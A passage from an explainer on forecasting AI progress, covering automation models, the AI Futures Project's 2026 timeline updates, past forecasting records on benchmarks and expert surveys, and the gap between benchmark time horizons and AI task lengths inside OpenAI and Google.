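| 1.5 (Kwa's lowest) | 2,100 times | 3.0 | Early 2029 |
| 2.85 (midpoint) | 2 million times | 5.7 | Late 2031 |
| 4.2 (Kwa's highest) | 2 billion times | 8.4 | Mid-2034 |

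Kwa's simulations let the growth of S change over time:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

L is the number of human researchers. Once AI can do 99% of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 1%, so each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human work. But extra labour has strongly diminishing returns (α is only about 0.2), so the hundredfold increase makes research only about 2.5 times as fast. Dividing by S^β represents how progress slows as the easier improvements run out.

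With these effects included, the median date for 99% automation was in 2032. The date depended most on v and β, which are hard to measure. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and calls the parameter values educated guesses. These values can't be checked against earlier years, because AI did too little of the research before 2025. Some assumptions are deliberately cautious. AI never takes over the last of the tasks, and the model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. Despite the uncertainty, Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

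### The 2026 updates to the AI Futures Model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also reduced its reliance on time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. It gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the forecast extends the trend in uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. That would take 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

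The forecast again depends on an uncertain starting value. Anthropic's employees had reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, based on METR's study of programmers, would delay it to spring 2030. Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three and, as they acknowledge, may have favoured values that gave the dates they already expected.

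The November update was a much bigger shift. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from the 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI that they had inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate and compared the result with several simpler forecasts:

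| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matching simulations only | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

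The earliest date deserves the least confidence because it comes from simulations that had very low probability under the model, and the failed prediction may mean that the model is wrong in some other way. Requiring the simulations to match an estimate for May 2026 as well made the date later. The input is also uncertain: with AI's share at 80%, METR's low and high figures for the total speed-up, 1.3 and 3, imply an AI effect of 1.2 or 2.4.

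All the forecasters on the team now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz thinks the general shift towards earlier dates is correct but worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also thinks forecasters should have made a large part of the shift months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving.

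### Adding breakthroughs as random jumps

Extending a smooth trend leaves out the possibility of another advance like reasoning models. Kokotajlo has raised the option of assigning a probability to new methods changing the slope in any given year. A forecaster can treat one-off jumps the same way.

This example again uses a working year as the target, with a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and a doubling time of seven months. It also assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random, once every four years on average, and that each one immediately quadruples the horizon. Quadrupling is two doublings, so each breakthrough brings the target forward by 14 months. The percentages in the table are the chances that models will have reached the target by each date.

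| Breakthroughs before the target | Jumps added to the 7-month trend | Past jumps first removed from the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Early 2028 (9%) | Late 2028 (15%) |
| One | Spring 2029 (54%) | Mid-2030 (67%) |
| None | Mid-2030 (100%) | Early 2032 (100%) |

The middle column counts breakthroughs twice, because METR's seven-month trend covers 2019 to early 2025 and so already includes the gains from GPT-3 and the first reasoning models. If similar jumps supplied an average of half a doubling a year, steady progress supplied only 1.2 of the trend's 1.7 doublings a year. The last column uses this slower rate between jumps. Its median is mid-2030, the same as in the plain seven-month trend, but its 80% range runs from late 2028 to early 2032. Random jumps mostly make the date less certain, unless breakthroughs become more frequent or larger than they were.

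The timing of a breakthrough matters more if the breakthrough changes the slope of the trend. Cutting the doubling time from seven months to four at the start would bring the working-year milestone forward by 22 months. The same change three years later would bring it forward by only seven months, because most of the wait would already be over.

The range also depends on how much progress would continue without breakthroughs. In Ge and colleagues' model, growth eventually stops unless a new technique arrives. If they are right, a long enough gap between breakthroughs could delay the target indefinitely, so early 2032 is not the latest possible date.

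## How forecasts of timing have fared

Since 2021, most forecasters have expected AI's benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. Forecasts of what AI would do outside benchmarks have overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others. A forecast can fail because its central estimate is wrong or because its range is too narrow. A median that is off by two years does little harm when the range is ten years wide but can ruin a plan based on a one-year range.

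### The competitions of 2021 to 2023

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest for superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They predicted the best scores in June 2022 on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and on MATH, which has problems from high-school mathematics contests. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper compared the forecasts with the results on their blog Planned Obsolescence.

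| Benchmark | Best score when introduced | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters' medians were too low, and their ranges were too narrow. They had thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely and had given almost no probability to 68% on MMLU. Their median for MATH was defensible, because "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that scores rose very slowly with model size. But the paper had also said that better algorithms could change this, and the superforecasters' range did not allow for that. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than they did.

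A year later Steinhardt made new forecasts for July 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. Two results are too few to show that his ranges had the right width.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was larger, with 169 superforecasters and experts in AI and other fields. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

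| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models raise all these scores together, so the record looks more like one large mistake than four separate ones.

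The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to be capturing 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. If other forecasters are a guide, they did not underestimate everything about AI either. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of publications.

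Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which favors such a program, but the result is still a reason not to adjust a trend on intuition alone.

### Better benchmark forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, at least one group of forecasters had largely stopped underestimating progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

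| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

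The median forecast was too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The largest errors were on revenue, where the forecast was too low, and public opinion, where it was too high. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than others at predicting benchmark results a year ahead. A good record on these short-term forecasts is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about more distant dates.

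### Surveys of experts

Surveys ask about those more distant dates, which can't be checked yet. They do show how quickly experts change their minds. AI Impacts put nearly identical questions to about 700 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. Over those 14 months, which included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, AI Impacts found that the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question:

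| Milestone | Median date in 2022 | Median date in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2164 | 2116 |

The two milestones sound almost the same, yet their 2023 medians are 69 years apart. This difference due to wording is about five times the 13 years by which the first median moved. A range based on only one of the questions leaves out this source of error.

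Some nearer milestones have already arrived, ahead of the forecasts. In mid-2022 the researchers expected AI to take years to manage a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could write one within months. The forecast for mathematics missed by far more. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the December 2024 survey. Its respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Each of these seven famous problems carries a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and in November internal Claude models proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

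The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel were closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040. That forecast was compatible with success in 2026 but didn't suggest it was likely that soon. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

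The panel also underestimated progress in coding. In late 2025, its median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so each correct answer was worth almost seven percentage points. Luck may explain some of the five-year error, but probably not most of it.

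In spring 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defined as affordable AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Interpolating roughly, the overall median moves to the late 2050s when the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century is included.

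The panel's near-term forecasts went out of date before the survey ended. Its experts expected the longest task that AI completes 80% of the time to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which matches METR's original trend of one doubling every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030, but even at the original trend, going from 3.1 hours to eight would take only about ten months.

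### Cotra's January forecast

Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 is a useful test because it included a range. For METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best horizon at the time was about five hours. Over the 13 months between that model's release and the end of 2026, those figures correspond to these doubling times:

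| Forecast | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 15 hours | 8.2 months |
| Median | 24 hours | 5.7 months |
| 80th percentile | 40 hours | 4.3 months |

The leading models of the previous year had doubled their horizon about every 3.8 months. Continuing that pace would have given a horizon of 54 hours, outside the forecast range. Cotra started from the long-run trend and raised the estimate a little in case the recent pace continued. Todd sees the same mistake in his own early forecasts, which were often halfway between the old trend and the new one.

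By early March, Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative and guessed on Planned Obsolescence that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November measurements suggest a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. If those figures are comparable, the January forecast was too low but not badly so, since one result in five should exceed an 80th percentile. The March guess looks too high so far. METR had changed its tasks by then, so both judgments are uncertain. Still, the episode suggests that a forecaster can overreact to a single impressive model.

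Cotra did not similarly revise another January forecast, a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of 2026. Research also requires judgment and creativity, which tests on longer software tasks don't necessarily measure.

Todd's formal forecasts from August 2025 had a similar record. Three results fell within his ranges, and the other two were much higher than he expected. He had forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% by September 2026. In his review, company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic. Advances they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

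### The authors' grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might become superhuman during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

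The predictions varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion, and the company reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of the predicted June. METR's 80% time horizon rose at 1.04 times the pace in the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

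The total also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, and counting all 15 equally would have given 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they chose to average by category, which gave a lower total.

The grade rose as more data came in. A note added to Lifland and Kokotajlo's post puts the pace at about 75% as of July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts it at 70% to 90% in August. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. This is only one measure, inferred from METR's uncertain estimate, so it doesn't mean everything in the scenario is ahead of schedule.

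Progress falling behind the scenario was less of a forecasting failure than it seemed, because the forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year but had somewhat later medians. They moved their dates later still during 2025, then earlier in 2026. A forecaster who always revises in the same direction should have made a larger change the first time, but this group has revised in both directions.

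### Shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam makes the strongest case that benchmark projections have been too optimistic. He uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to find the task length at which the models succeed 80% of the time, and compares it with projections for the same models. The projected task length is 33 times as long as the one in the staff data at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. For the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114, respectively.

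Naam's most striking comparison is between the best models of 1 September 2026 and the internal data. The best models' projected horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's, and implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. But the 26.7 hours come from converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into time horizons, and this conversion seems to give much longer horizons than METR has measured. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours and doubling every 3.6 months gives only about eight hours by September. Todd, writing in October, similarly thought that six hours by the end of the year was on track. With eight hours, the gap at OpenAI is still very large, at about 40-fold.

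Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports OpenAI data showing that success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty during 2026, and that staff gave agents longer and more complex tasks. But they rarely used agents for high-level planning. Google DeepMind's data show that people were still involved in most code changes there.

Naam lists three objections from critics. The first is that the index may be a poor basis for projections, which gives some reason to doubt the 26.7 hours. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, but that can't explain a gap between projections and results for the same models. The third is that some of the tasks that staff attempt may be impossible, which could matter a great deal.

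### How benchmarks and everyday work can both be right

Consider a model that completes eight-hour benchmark tasks 80% of the time, with success falling as tasks get longer at the rate used earlier for METR's curve (β = 0.6). In everyday work, some requests fail regardless of length, perhaps because a file is missing or nobody has explained what they want. The 80% horizon then shrinks quickly:

| Requests that fail regardless of length | 0% | 10% | 15% | 18% | 19% |
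|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8 hours | 3.6 hours | 1.6 hours | 34 minutes | 15 minutes |

When 19% of requests are hopeless, the everyday horizon at 80% success is about a thirtieth of the benchmark horizon, even though the model is equally capable in both cases. That gap is close to the one Naam found. At 20%, the model can't reach 80% success on tasks of any length. The 50% horizon falls much less, from about 40 hours to 23. If hopeless requests are the main explanation for the gap, the companies' data should therefore show a far smaller gap at 50% success.

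METR's task times may add to the gap because they come from people new to the code, who may take longer than people who know it. A model that completes a task could then get credit for a longer one on the benchmark than it would for the same task in a workplace.

Neither explanation accounts for Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections. A constant share of hopeless requests would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. But growth would look slower if staff gave models harder work as they improved, as OpenAI's staff seem to have done, or if models were improving less at messy work than at tasks with a clear test of success. Giving old and new models the same sample of everyday tasks would distinguish these two causes.

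Short internal horizons are compatible with high revenue. A programmer can benefit from an agent that fails often, as long as checking its work takes less time than doing the work themselves. Forecasters could therefore underestimate benchmark scores and sales while overestimating how much work AI can do unsupervised.

### The width and direction of future ranges

Making a range wider doesn't help if all the extra width is on the wrong side. In August 2026 three members of the AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, the AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers:

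| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The ranges are about 3, 23 and 43 years wide, but they start within five months of each other. Within three months, METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised all three forecasters in the early direction, where even the widest range left little room for error. The long tails toward later dates may still prove right, since progress could stall for reasons that don't show up in recent trends.

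Disagreement between forecasters is another reason to widen a range. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. Including both doubles the variance, so the range should be about 1.4 times (the square root of two) as wide as a typical expert's own. Even that may be too narrow if the experts share a mistake, as they apparently did about mathematics.

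For benchmarks, the record supports starting from the recent trend and leaving more room for early dates than most forecasters have. It doesn't support moving every forecast earlier, because the medians for 2025 were already close on several tests and Cotra's March guess probably went too far. For everyday work, the evidence supports later dates. The table shows when AI might complete tasks of a working month, about 167 hours, 80% of the time, starting from eight hours on METR's tasks and 12 minutes inside OpenAI in September 2026:

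| Kind of task | 3.6 months per doubling | 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | End of 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| Work inside OpenAI, by Naam's figures | Summer 2029 | Spring 2032 |

A 40-fold gap is a little over five doublings, so it delays the milestone by 19 months at the faster pace and by about three years at the slower one. If horizons on everyday work keep growing as slowly as Naam found, the delay will be longer, and a forecast range for that work should extend well beyond 2032.
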